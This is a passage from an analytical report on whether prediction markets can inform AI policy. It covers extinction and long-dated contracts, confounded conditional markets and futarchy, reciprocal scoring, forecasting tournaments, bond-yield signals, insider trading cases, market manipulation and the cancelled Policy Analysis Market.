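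Each new contract can define a break-in or a pause differently, whereas a statistical office publishes its definitions and keeps them much the same from month to month. A newspaper or ministry that quotes a price on AI should therefore state exactly what triggers payment, how much money has been traded and who will decide the outcome. For Kalshi's pause contract in early 2026, that would have meant reporting the price as the chance that any of four companies would pause any AI research, based on $27,258 of trading.

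## Catastrophes, distant dates and conditional questions

A contract on a break-in or a safety pause resolves within a year or so, and the winner can spend the money. Many of the questions that matter most to governments are harder to bet on. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, a bet on 2050 ties up money for decades, and nobody learns what would have happened under a policy the government rejected. Researchers have devised substitutes for ordinary betting on such questions, but most of the evidence for these methods comes from easier questions.

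### Payouts after a disaster

Suppose an exchange lists a contract that pays $1 if AI causes human extinction by 2036. A trader who puts the chance at 20 per cent should still pay nothing for it, because she would be dead whenever it paid. A seller keeps the money in every future where he is alive to spend it. The price should therefore fall to almost zero, whatever traders believe. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay about a 2022 forecasting contest, makes the same point that nobody can reward a forecaster for correctly predicting extinction.

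Smaller disasters leave winning traders alive but change how much their money is worth to them. Traders weight each outcome by the value of an extra dollar in it, as did the company that wanted to insure itself against a break-in. If a disaster with a 5 per cent chance would make people poor enough to double the value of a dollar to them, a contract on it would cost about 9.5 cents. If shortages or a bank failure would halve the value of a dollar, the same contract would cost about 2.6 cents. A government would have to guess which effect was larger before it could interpret the price.

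The same problem affects contracts on very good outcomes. If traders expect advanced AI to make everyone rich, they will not pay much for a contract that pays out only after that happens.

### The cost of waiting

Long waits for payment distort prices even if money keeps its value. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI disaster kills a million people within ten years, and every trader knows the true probability is 5 per cent. The exchange pays no interest on stakes, but traders want a return of 4 per cent a year, which would turn $1 into $1.48 over ten years.

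- Someone who buys "yes" can expect 5 cents in ten years. That is worth 5 / 1.48, or 3.4 cents, today, so she buys only if the price is lower than that.
- Someone who buys "no" can expect 95 cents, which is worth 64.2 cents today. A "no" contract costs $1 minus the price of "yes", so he buys only if "yes" costs more than 35.8 cents.

When the price is between about 3 and 36 cents, nobody can profit by holding the contract to the end. A price of 30 cents could last for years even if every trader knew it was six times too high. A trader could make money sooner by reselling the contract, but only if others first moved the price in the right direction.

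Interest on stakes narrows this range. If the exchange invests the dollar at 3 per cent a year and gives the winner the proceeds, the range shrinks to 4.5 to 14 cents. At 4 per cent the range disappears, and the price should settle at 5 cents. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in 2024, but professional traders may want a much higher return than a savings account pays. If they require 10 per cent and the exchange pays 4, the range is 3 to 46 cents.

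### Conditional contracts and futarchy

A government could have an accurate probability of disaster and still not know how to prevent one. Sarma and colleagues think this is one reason officials make little use of forecasts, and recommend asking how the outlook would change under different policies.

A conditional contract takes effect only if a stated condition is met. Suppose a trader pays 20 cents for a contract on war, conditional on the United States moving troops to a region. If the troops stay home, the exchange cancels the contract and refunds her 20 cents. If they move, she gets $1 if war follows and nothing otherwise.

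An exchange can also derive conditional probabilities from the prices of ordinary contracts, as Hanson showed in his 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*. If a contract on "troops move and war follows" costs 6 cents and one on "troops move" costs 30 cents, the implied chance of war after a troop movement is 6 / 30, or 20 per cent. A second pair of contracts gives the chance of war if the troops stay, so an adviser can compare the two probabilities.

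In *Futarchy*, Robin Hanson, who designed the automated market maker, proposes using such comparisons to decide policy. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, which might start with GDP and add health, leisure, inequality and the environment. Traders would then bet on what that measure would be if a proposal became law and if it did not. If market prices clearly implied that the proposal would raise welfare, it would become law. Hanson argues that countries often adopt harmful policies although some people know better, and that a market pays those people to share what they know without putting them in charge.

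Futarchy would handle extinction risk badly. Suppose a policy would make survivors 2 per cent richer but carried a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. Traders can collect only if people survive, and welfare is higher in those futures, so they would bid up the contract and the policy would pass. Elected representatives would need some other way to block it.

### Why a useful pause can look harmful

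Conditional prices have a more general problem, which also affects smaller risks. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. The government has confidential information about which it is, and traders do not. A pause in AI development halves the chance of serious harm in either case.

| | Dangerous world | Safe world |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government pauses AI development | 80% | 10% |
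| Chance of harm without a pause | 20% | 2% |
| Chance of harm with a pause | 10% | 1% |

Of 1,000 such hypothetical cases, half are dangerous. The government pauses in 400 dangerous cases and 50 safe ones. Harm follows in 40 of those dangerous cases and, on average, 0.5 of the safe ones, or 9 per cent of all pauses. The government does not pause in the other 100 dangerous cases and 450 safe ones. Harm follows in 20 of those dangerous cases and 9 of the safe ones, or 5.3 per cent of cases without a pause.

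Well-informed traders would therefore price harm at 9 cents given a pause and 5.3 cents without one. Yet always pausing, rather than never pausing, would halve the rate of harm from 11 to 5.5 per cent. The prices are correct as conditional probabilities, but they combine the effect of a pause with the evidence of danger that a pause provides. An official who took them as advice would wrongly conclude that pausing nearly doubled the risk.

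Statisticians call this problem confounding. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* applied the idea to futarchy in 2015. In 2022 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, compared conditional markets to medical studies without random assignment. People with high vitamin D levels have lower death rates, partly because they are richer and thinner. Similarly, traders might think a new chief executive would do better than Elon Musk but still expect a low Tesla share price if the board fired him, because they assume a falling price would have caused the dismissal.

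*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. A government is most likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may still predict more deaths if the government requires masks than if it doesn't.

### Deciding partly at random

Medical researchers avoid confounding by assigning treatments at random, and a government could do something similar. Before each decision on a pause, it would draw lots. In 95 per cent of cases it would decide as usual, and the exchange would cancel every contract. In the other 5 per cent it would decide by coin toss, and the exchange would settle the contracts. The coin toss doesn't depend on the danger, so the prices would be 5.5 cents with a pause and 11 cents without one, correctly showing that pausing halves the risk.

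Under this scheme, the exchange would cancel each conditional contract 39 times out of 40, so a sponsor might have to make the payouts 40 times as large to keep traders interested. The government would also have to leave some dangerous projects running because of a coin toss, and explain this to voters if one of them caused a disaster.

In his post *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests a less disruptive version. The authorities would randomly reject about 5 per cent of the changes they were going to accept, but would never adopt a change they were going to reject. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change, although estimates of what happens after one could still be biased. A reader asked in the comments whether the contract would also have to depend on the decision having been random.

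The pause example suggests that the reader is right. If the government randomly rejects 5 per cent of pauses, the chance of harm without a pause rises only from 5.3 to 5.8 per cent, because most cases without a pause are still safe. But a separate contract on the randomly rejected pauses would show an 18 per cent chance of harm, which can fairly be compared with the 9 per cent chance for the pauses that went ahead.

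Rejecting pauses in this way would also cause about two extra cases of harm in every 1,000 decisions. A government might accept that for a rule on reporting deadlines, where a mistake is easy to correct, but it should not if "harm" means a catastrophe.

### Hanson's replies

Hanson has discussed this bias since 1999 and considers it avoidable. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, argues that it arises only if events happen in a particular order: traders set a price, then new information appears, and then somebody uses that information to decide. He recommends several ways to prevent this:

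- let the people who will make the decision, or who know what they know, trade in the market
- announce the moment of decision in advance and use prices from a short period just before it
- let the market price settle the decision, so that the authorities cannot act on anything else
- if the timing is uncertain, run a new market at each possible moment of decision and include "wait" as an option

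In the pause example, officials who knew that the world was dangerous would buy until the prices reached 10 cents with a pause and 20 cents without one, and the comparison would then be correct.

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight doubts that putting the market in charge is enough, and gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B has a 59 per cent chance of always landing heads and a 41 per cent chance of always landing tails. People bet on heads for each coin, the organiser tosses whichever coin has the higher price, and everyone who bet on the other gets their money back. Dynomight argues that traders will pay more for coin B, although it is slightly less likely to land heads. They win if somebody discovers that it always lands heads, and if somebody discovers that it always lands tails, its price collapses and they get a refund.

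Bolton Bailey tried this with real traders and revealed the nature of coin B a day before the market closed. Until then, traders bid its price far above coin A's, as Dynomight had predicted. After that, the prices became accurate. Hanson accepts that the early prices were badly biased, but says a sensible organiser would not use them, because more information was still to come.

Dynomight also offers a proof that no payout formula can make traders always bid their true beliefs if low prices cancel the bets. One commenter replied that the distortion fades as an option nears winning, since a trader can no longer count on a refund. If so, a government could pay some attention to which option was leading but should ignore the prices of the others.

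Hanson's remedies work better for a company deciding whether to replace its chief executive than for a government deciding whether to pause AI. New evidence about a dangerous model may arrive at any time, and it would be reckless for a government to wait for the market to respond or to follow a price set before the evidence arrived. The people with the best information work for the developers, and Kalshi already bars them from trading on a pause. Conditional prices are still useful for AI policy, but officials should treat them as correlations and ask what else would be true if the policy had passed.

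### Short-term proxies

Traders can avoid a long wait by betting on an earlier event that would change the estimate of the later one. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent. She thinks a certain warning sign has a 60 per cent chance of appearing by 2030 if the catastrophe is going to happen, and a 20 per cent chance if it is not. If the sign appears, her estimate should rise to 43 per cent, and if it does not, it should fall to 11 per cent. A contract on the warning sign would pay out in a few years, when traders could still collect their winnings.

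The hard part is finding such events. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who were asked to draw trees of events that would make catastrophe more or less likely. The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions.

In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds the most. They expected one of the best questions to close the gap by only about one percentage point. The two groups disagreed mainly about what would happen after the warning signs.

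A proxy also depends on a link to catastrophe that nobody has tested. The 60 and 20 per cent in the example are guesses about worlds that end in catastrophe, and no one has a record of such worlds to check them against. A prominent proxy could become less informative if developers trained their models to avoid that warning sign.

### Bets paid in advance

Two people can bet on extinction if the one who doubts it pays first. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of extinction within ten years and a worried friend thinks there is a 20 per cent chance. The sceptic gives the friend $1,000 now, which she can spend before the disaster she fears, and she repays him with interest if they are both still alive after ten years. If both want a return of 4 per cent a year, he will accept any repayment above $1,495, and she will agree to any below $1,850.

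The economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made such a bet in 2017. Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. A probability is hard to infer from these terms because it depends on the interest rate at which Yudkowsky could otherwise have borrowed. If that rate was 2 per cent above inflation, he should have taken the bet only if he thought AI had at least a 35 per cent chance of ending the world by 2030. At 4 per cent above inflation, a 17 per cent chance would have been enough.

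The bet is in effect a loan from the sceptic, who has to trust the borrower to repay it. Someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save for the repayment. An exchange could demand security, but then the borrower could not spend the money, which would defeat the purpose of paying her in advance. This limits such bets to small sums between people who trust each other. A few private bets are weak evidence of what informed people in general believe.

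### Scoring forecasters against one another

When nobody can check the answer, an organiser can still pay forecasters for agreeing with other good forecasters. Karger and colleagues call their version reciprocal scoring. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, divides them into two teams that cannot talk to each other, and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. If a forecaster expects the other team to work carefully, her best guess at its median is her best guess at the truth.

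Organisers can use this method to ask directly about cause and effect, because they can score the answers without any event having to happen. For example, forecasters estimate deaths under current conditions, and then deaths if the government introduced a mask rule immediately and nothing else changed. The difference is the estimated effect of the rule, without the confounding of a conditional contract.

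Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers could later be checked. They asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. People in the first group could win $100 for forecasts close to the real outcome, and people in the second for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters. People in the third had an equal chance of a prize whatever they forecast. On a standardised scale where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 in the first group, −0.52 in the second and −0.34 in the third.

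Scoring people against a panel therefore worked about as well as scoring them against reality, and clearly better than not scoring them. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, panel scoring did slightly worse. But these questions are much easier than the ones a government would need the method for, because everyone could look up recent temperatures and oil prices.

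In August 2020, two teams of skilled forecasters estimated how many American lives 13 pandemic policies would save. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but this does not prove that either team was right, since both may have read the same epidemiologists. They expected a package of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, more than 40,000 in 2020. Later studies supported parts of the ranking but found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders. The forecasters' median estimate of deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the official count was almost 379,000.

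Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people might cheat or cut corners. If everyone expects everyone else to copy the result of a quick web search, copying it is the best way to win. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on an answer. In an anonymous survey of the pandemic forecasters, 7 of the 19 respondents said they had sometimes given forecasts that differed from their true beliefs, by about 15 per cent on average.

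Private information is a bigger problem for AI. In the researchers' model, a forecaster's best report is a weighted average of her own estimate and what she expects others to say:

report = (α × own estimate + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π)

Here α measures how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, and π is the size of the prize for agreeing. Suppose a developer's employee has read an internal log and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a break-in occurred, but expects the other team to say 30 per cent. If the prize matters to her three times as much as the truth, she should report 42.5 per cent. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, so that somebody on the other side will probably find the same information, but this works only for information others can find, such as an obscure article, and not for a secret log. Reciprocal scoring can help a government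 collect careful judgements of public evidence, but it discourages people from revealing what only they know.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to apply these ideas to catastrophes was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute reports that 169 superforecasters and experts took part. They made forecasts, discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. Since nobody could score forecasts for 2100, the organisers paid bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and accurately predicting others' forecasts.

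The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6 per cent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 and 1 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

Experts and superforecasters were paid to debate existential risk for four months, but hardly anyone changed their mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought because no result would embarrass them for decades. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were. Participants also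 offered simpler explanations, describing slow written exchanges with mostly anonymous teammates. One commenter pointed out that 51 per cent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters.

People who were better at predicting others' forecasts also gave lower estimates of the risk. This may be because most people assume that others think roughly as they do. If low estimates are common in a group, the people who hold them will predict the group well without knowing any more about AI than the rest. The pattern therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the lower estimates are more reliable.

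Short-term accuracy did not settle the dispute either. By 2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on these barely correlated with views on long-term risk. Experts did better on AI. They had given an average probability of 24.6 per cent to the progress that occurred on four tests, while superforecasters had given 9.7 per cent. Across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030.

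How organisers ask about very small risks can affect the estimates more than whom they ask. In a related survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's employees, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, but offered no test of this. A government should therefore not base a policy on the difference between a 1 per cent and a 6 per cent chance of extinction. The fact that both groups gave figures far above zero is more informative.

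### Markets that resolve themselves

Researchers have also tried to combine agreement-based scoring with a market. The wider field is called peer prediction, and it pays people according to how their answers relate to those of others. A persistent difficulty is that everyone can earn a reward by giving the same uninformative answer. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, describe a design that pays nothing in that case:

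1. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and state a probability.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. If this is 5 per cent, it will collect 20 forecasts on average.
3. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee.
4. Everyone else gains or loses according to whether they moved the forecast closer to the final one.

If the previous forecast was p, the new one is q and the final one is r, the payment is proportional to

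r × ln(q / p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

Suppose a forecaster raises the market's probability from 50 to 80 per cent. With a scale of $1,000, she gains $123 if the market closes at 75 per cent and loses $154 if it closes at 55 per cent.

The final forecaster has seen everything the others reported, so the final forecast is used as a proxy for the truth. Nobody knows in advance who will be last, which makes the position hard to exploit. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning no one gains by lying if everyone else is honest.

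The proof assumes that forecasters are fully rational, start from the same beliefs and have evidence that is independent once the truth is known. Forecasters who disagree about AI as strongly as those in the tournament clearly do not start from the same beliefs, and two employees who have read the same incident log do not have independent evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues also acknowledge that experiments with peer prediction have had mixed results.

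*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical of settling an ordinary market at its own closing price, and calls such a market a bubble with no fundamental value. Researchers once settled a market on whether scientific findings would replicate this way, because the replications were taking too long. Its prices had correctly predicted 75 per cent of the outcomes, but this is not evidence for the method, because the traders had believed they were betting on the real results.

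*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) describes the random closing as a clever safeguard but warns that the design needs each person to take part only once. On an anonymous exchange, someone could return under another name and push the final forecast towards their earlier bet. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes settling a market on evidence that traders submit and outsiders could inspect. This would suit a regulator better than a number alone, but somebody has to judge the evidence, and the paper finds that the guarantees of peer prediction do not straightforwardly apply if the judges are also traders.

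### Interest rates

Bond markets may already contain expectations about AI, with far more money behind them than any prediction market. Economists often describe the long-term interest rate, after inflation, with a formula such as

r = ρ + θ × g + x

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth in their spending, θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer, and x is the annual chance of extinction. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. In both cases borrowers must offer more interest to attract lenders.

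An investor who expects either outcome can bet on it by selling long-term bonds short. If other investors come to agree with her, interest rates rise, bond prices fall, and she can take her profit before anything happens. She can therefore profit from predicting a catastrophe she would not survive, but only if others come to expect it in time.

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning in 2023. They found that countries with higher real interest rates had tended to grow faster afterwards, and argued that the low rates of the time meant investors did not expect AI to transform the world soon. In 2025, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term American bond yields had typically fallen around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Under the simple formula, this means investors had become less confident of a boom, less afraid of extinction,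 or both.

A government could not act on such a reading alone, because the formula can give the same rate whether investors expect fast growth or fear extinction. Let ρ be 1 per cent and θ be 1. With growth of 2 per cent and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3 per cent. It rises to 11 per cent if investors come to expect growth of 10 per cent, or if they expect growth of 2 per cent and an 8 per cent annual chance of extinction. Government borrowing, central banks and fear of recession also move rates, and few bond traders have inside knowledge of AI.

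## Insider trading, manipulation and the law

Employees of frontier developers know the facts that a prediction market on AI is meant to reveal. If they trade on those facts, they usually breach a duty to their employer, take money from less informed traders, and may commit a crime. Without their trades, the price reflects little beyond what a careful newspaper reader could have guessed. In 2026, exchanges and prosecutors cracked down on insider trading, while Congress and federal regulators worked on new limits for contracts about violence and death.

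### Why insiders drive other traders away

A market maker loses money to anyone who already knows the outcome. She has to recover it from everyone else by selling at a higher price and buying at a lower one. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the break-in contract will pay its $1. Insiders know whether it will, and other people buy and sell in equal numbers for unrelated reasons. If half of all traders are insiders, three-quarters of traders buy when a confirmation is coming and only a quarter buy when it is not. The chance of a confirmation, given that somebody wants to buy, is then

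(0.3 × 0.75) / (0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25) = 0.56

She must therefore charge at least 56 cents to break even. The same reasoning gives the price at which she can afford to buy.

| Share of traders who are insiders | She sells at | She buys at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 cents | 30 cents |
| 10% | 34 cents | 26 cents |
| 50% | 56 cents | 13 cents |

Few outsiders would accept a gap of 43 cents, and without them the insiders would have nobody to trade with. A sponsor could keep the market open by covering the losses, but a government that did so would be paying employees to breach confidentiality.

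US commodities law allows some trading on private information, so a wheat farmer may trade on what he knows about his own harvest. But since 2011 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of prediction markets, has barred people from trading on important confidential information in breach of a duty of trust. Employees of AI companies normally owe such a duty, so the legality of trading on this kind of information depends largely on whether the employer has agreed to it.

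### The dismissal at OpenAI

In February 2026 OpenAI dismissed an employee over bets on prediction markets, as Wired first reported. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* repeats the company's finding that the employee had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026).

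Wired also cited an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company, which had searched Polymarket's public records for suspicious bets on OpenAI. It flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets, the pseudonymous accounts from which people trade cryptocurrency. Some were bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. After OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, someone with a new wallet bet on his return, won more than $16,000 and then stopped betting from it. In the 40 hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser, bets totaling $309,486 on the launch date came from 13 wallets with no trading history.

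The 13 new wallets are hard to explain without a leak, but the analysis can't show who leaked or how often. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the dismissed employee owned any of the 60 wallets. One person can open several wallets, and suppliers or journalists may also learn a launch date in advance. Anyone who searches years of bets for well-timed ones will also find some that were just lucky.

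Even if insiders made all 77 bets, the public gained little from them. The browser bets gave about 40 hours' notice of a new product. The bets in the two articles were about launches and Altman's job, not safety, because insiders can only bet on the questions an exchange lists.

Other employers have had the same problem. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) reports that in May 2026 prosecutors charged a Google employee with making more than $1 million on Polymarket by using inside information about what people were searching for. *Mr Beast fires video editor who Kalshi said had 'near-perfect' trading record* (Pollard, 2026) covers a similar dismissal at a YouTube star's company.

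Kalshi now checks suspicious bettors against employment records and social media. It opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and, by its own account, more than that in the first three months of 2026. It has also begun checking where people work before letting them trade in selected markets, according to Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales*.

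### Bets on military strikes

The largest study of suspicious trading concerns war, not AI. *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (August 2026), by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a non-profit research group, examined 78,496 "longshot" bets on Polymarket and the 12,355 wallets that placed them. A longshot was a bet of at least $2,500 at a price of 35 cents or less. The study covered every market that had settled by May 5, 2026.

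The Anti-Corruption Data Collective gave the name "Orca" to wallets that bet on only one or two types of market and won at least 75 per cent of their longshot bets. It found 556 Orcas, of which 152 had bet on military events and together won more than $8 million. Its summary, *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, adds that more than half of the Orcas placed their first longshot bet within two days of opening an account. The Orcas' average return was 132 per cent, while high-volume traders and automated accounts lost slightly on average.

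*Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) emphasises that the military Orcas won 97.2 per cent of the time. That figure is weak evidence because the researchers selected these wallets for winning. If 1,000 people with no inside information each placed one fairly priced bet at 35 cents, about 350 would win and have a perfect record.

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's earlier report, *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), contains a more convincing result because it counts losing bets as well as winning ones. Of all longshot bets on military markets, 52 per cent won, although at fair prices no more than about 35 per cent should have. Many of these bets concerned the same few events and so won or lost together, which makes the excess of wins less certain than the number of bets implies. Some bettors may also have read public signs of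 an attack unusually well. Insider trading probably still explains part of the excess.

The researchers also found that other traders copied the Orcas. Around the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026, Orcas bet first, and high-volume traders and automated accounts followed. Landymore describes a bet placed hours before the bombing of Iran that two other traders copied with bets of $200,000 and $100,000. They could see the original bet because Polymarket records trades on a public ledger. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective warns that foreign militaries and intelligence agencies can watch the same ledger. The group wants Congress to ban the markets most exposed to insiders, because investigations take months and the money often disappears into accounts that pool many customers' funds.

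Prosecutors have taken at least one such case to court. They allege that Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US special forces soldier, used advance knowledge of the operation against Venezuela's president to bet about $33,000 on Polymarket and won more than $400,000. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is set for December 7, 2026, according to This Week in Gambling's *US Senate Passes DEATH BETS Act*.

### Leaks, whistleblowers and internal markets

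Some people want AI companies' staff to trade on prediction markets. The forum post *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* argues that markets could keep the public and policymakers aware of what is happening inside the companies, partly by drawing out insiders' private information. It suggests subsidising the important markets. Gizmodo reports that Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, told Axios in 2025 that his exchange "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market".

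The post accepts that markets could also leak dangerous information. In the Medicare breach, for example, Services Australia did not know about the weakness in its portal until September 2026. If a contract had named the agency and its price had jumped in August, criminals would have had a good reason to examine the portal before the agency repaired it. A contract on break-ins anywhere in the world would reveal much less. Contracts on a model's size or training method could also reveal trade secrets to competitors.

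Betting also changes employees' incentives. Someone who discovers a break-in could make more money by telling nobody until she has finished betting that it will be confirmed. After that she profits from a quick confirmation, so she may tip off a regulator. But a colleague who has bet against confirmation profits if the company conceals the incident, and he may be the person responsible for reporting it.

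Whistleblowing is a better channel for most serious facts. An employee who goes to a regulator can supply the incident log, explain it and answer questions, whereas a trader only moves a price. A regulator who saw the break-in contract rise from 30 to 80 cents would not know which system to inspect. Whistleblowers also have some legal protection, while a trader who uses the same log risks dismissal and prosecution. An AI regulator could compete with trading profits by paying whistleblowers, as US financial regulators do with 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties they collect in large cases.

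A market has an advantage when many employees have doubts but none has evidence of a violation. Fifty engineers may each think a monitoring system will probably fail its next test. None has much to report, but a price could combine their opinions.

A developer could obtain that price legally by running a market for its own staff and giving each employee the same starting sum. They would trade with the company's permission, could not lose their own savings and would not profit at outsiders' expense. An embedded evaluator or a regulator could see the prices and choose some of the questions. At $200 for each of 500 employees, the market would cost at most $100,000, a fifth of what OpenAI was spending each day in October to search old records for break-ins.

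An internal market seems the best way to use insiders' knowledge, but companies have reasons to refuse. Prices would spread information between teams that managers want to keep apart, the objection a Waymo vice-president raised. Prices could also become evidence in court. If in June the price had implied an 80 per cent chance of a break-in, the company could hardly claim in September that nobody had suspected one. Employees would also need anonymity, since a manager who could see individual bets would know who doubted his project. And an internal market can't reveal what no employee knows, such as the Medicare breach before OpenAI's review found it.

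### What it costs to move a price

A manipulator accepts a loss on a trade to change what other people believe. A developer about to sell shares might want the information market to show a low risk of a break-in, while a rival or an investor betting against the company might want it to show a high one.

Hanson's automated market maker gives an exact cost. If the true probability is p and the manipulator moves the price from p to q, the expected loss is

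b × [p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))]

where b again controls how slowly the price moves. Lowering the break-in contract from 30 to 10 cents costs about $154 on average if b is $1,000, and about $7,700 if b is $50,000. Either sum is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

A trader who knows that the true chance is 30 per cent can move the price back and expect to earn the $154 that the manipulator loses. The manipulator then has to pay again to distort the price. Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that a manipulator can make prices more accurate, because the prospect of easy profits encourages others to investigate.

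Early experiments mostly supported this optimism. The economist Colin Camerer placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks in the 1990s and cancelled them before the race, with little lasting effect on the odds. In a laboratory market that Hanson, Oprea and David Porter described in 2006, the researchers paid some traders to push the price up, but this did not make it less accurate because the other traders allowed for the bias. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf made random trades on the Iowa Electronic Markets during the 2000 presidential campaign and found that prices soon returned close to their earlier levels.

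A determined trader can delay the correction of a price for longer. In the last two weeks of the 2012 presidential campaign, one account placed about a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney at Intrade, an exchange based in Ireland. It lost nearly $4 million, a small sum compared with the cost of a presidential campaign. David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi, who analysed the trades, thought manipulation was a plausible motive.

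In the largest and least reassuring experiment, Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi made random trades in 817 markets on Manifold, the play-money site. They reported in 2025 that the effects on prices faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later. Prices recovered better in markets with more traders, more trading and an outside source of probabilities. Most AI risk contracts lack all three advantages, although people may correct errors faster when real money is at stake.

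Even markets on popular subjects can depend on a few traders. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026) reports that 1 per cent of wallets accounted for 68 per cent of the midterm betting on Polymarket. A few people could therefore move many prices, although this concentration is not a sign of manipulation, since skilled traders usually bet the most.

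Secrecy makes the problem worse for AI. Traders can check election prices against polls, but they have no equivalent for prices on an unreleased model. If they expect insiders to trade, they may treat any sudden large bet as a sign of inside information. A manipulator could open a new wallet, imitate an Orca and let copiers push the price further with their own money.

### Making the event happen

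Some traders can decide the outcome they bet on. In October 2025 Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, ended an earnings call by reading out a list of words that people had bet would come up. He did no harm, but he showed how easily one person can decide how a contract settles. An engineer at an AI company could delay a release past a deadline or leave a safeguard switched off to win a bet.

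Limits on bet size reduce the temptation to cause the event being bet on, but don't remove it. At PredictIt's limit of $850, a trader who paid 10 cents per contract could still make $7,650 by causing the event. Few people would start a war for that sum, but someone might provoke a break-in. The sponsor of a break-in market should therefore keep the possible winnings small, even though this also reduces the reward for research.

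The extreme version of this danger appears in *Assassination Politics*, a 1995 essay in which Jim Bell, an American engineer, proposed that people bet anonymously on the dates when officials would die. A killer could bet on a date, kill the official that day and collect the winnings. Few contracts on today's exchanges resemble this scheme, but it helps explain why lawmakers treat bets on death differently from bets on inflation.

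### The Policy Analysis Market

The US government once tried to build a market on political violence and instability. From 2001 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, funded work on what became the Policy Analysis Market, which Hanson helped to design. Traders would have forecast military activity, political stability and economic growth in eight Middle Eastern countries. They could also have bet on combinations, such as how American military involvement would affect a country's stability. Trading was due to start in October 2003.

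A sample screen on the project's website showed some events that were more dramatic, including the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack. On July 28, 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan called a press conference about it. Wyden condemned "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism". The Pentagon cancelled the market the next day, and John Poindexter, whose office at DARPA had run the programme, resigned within weeks.

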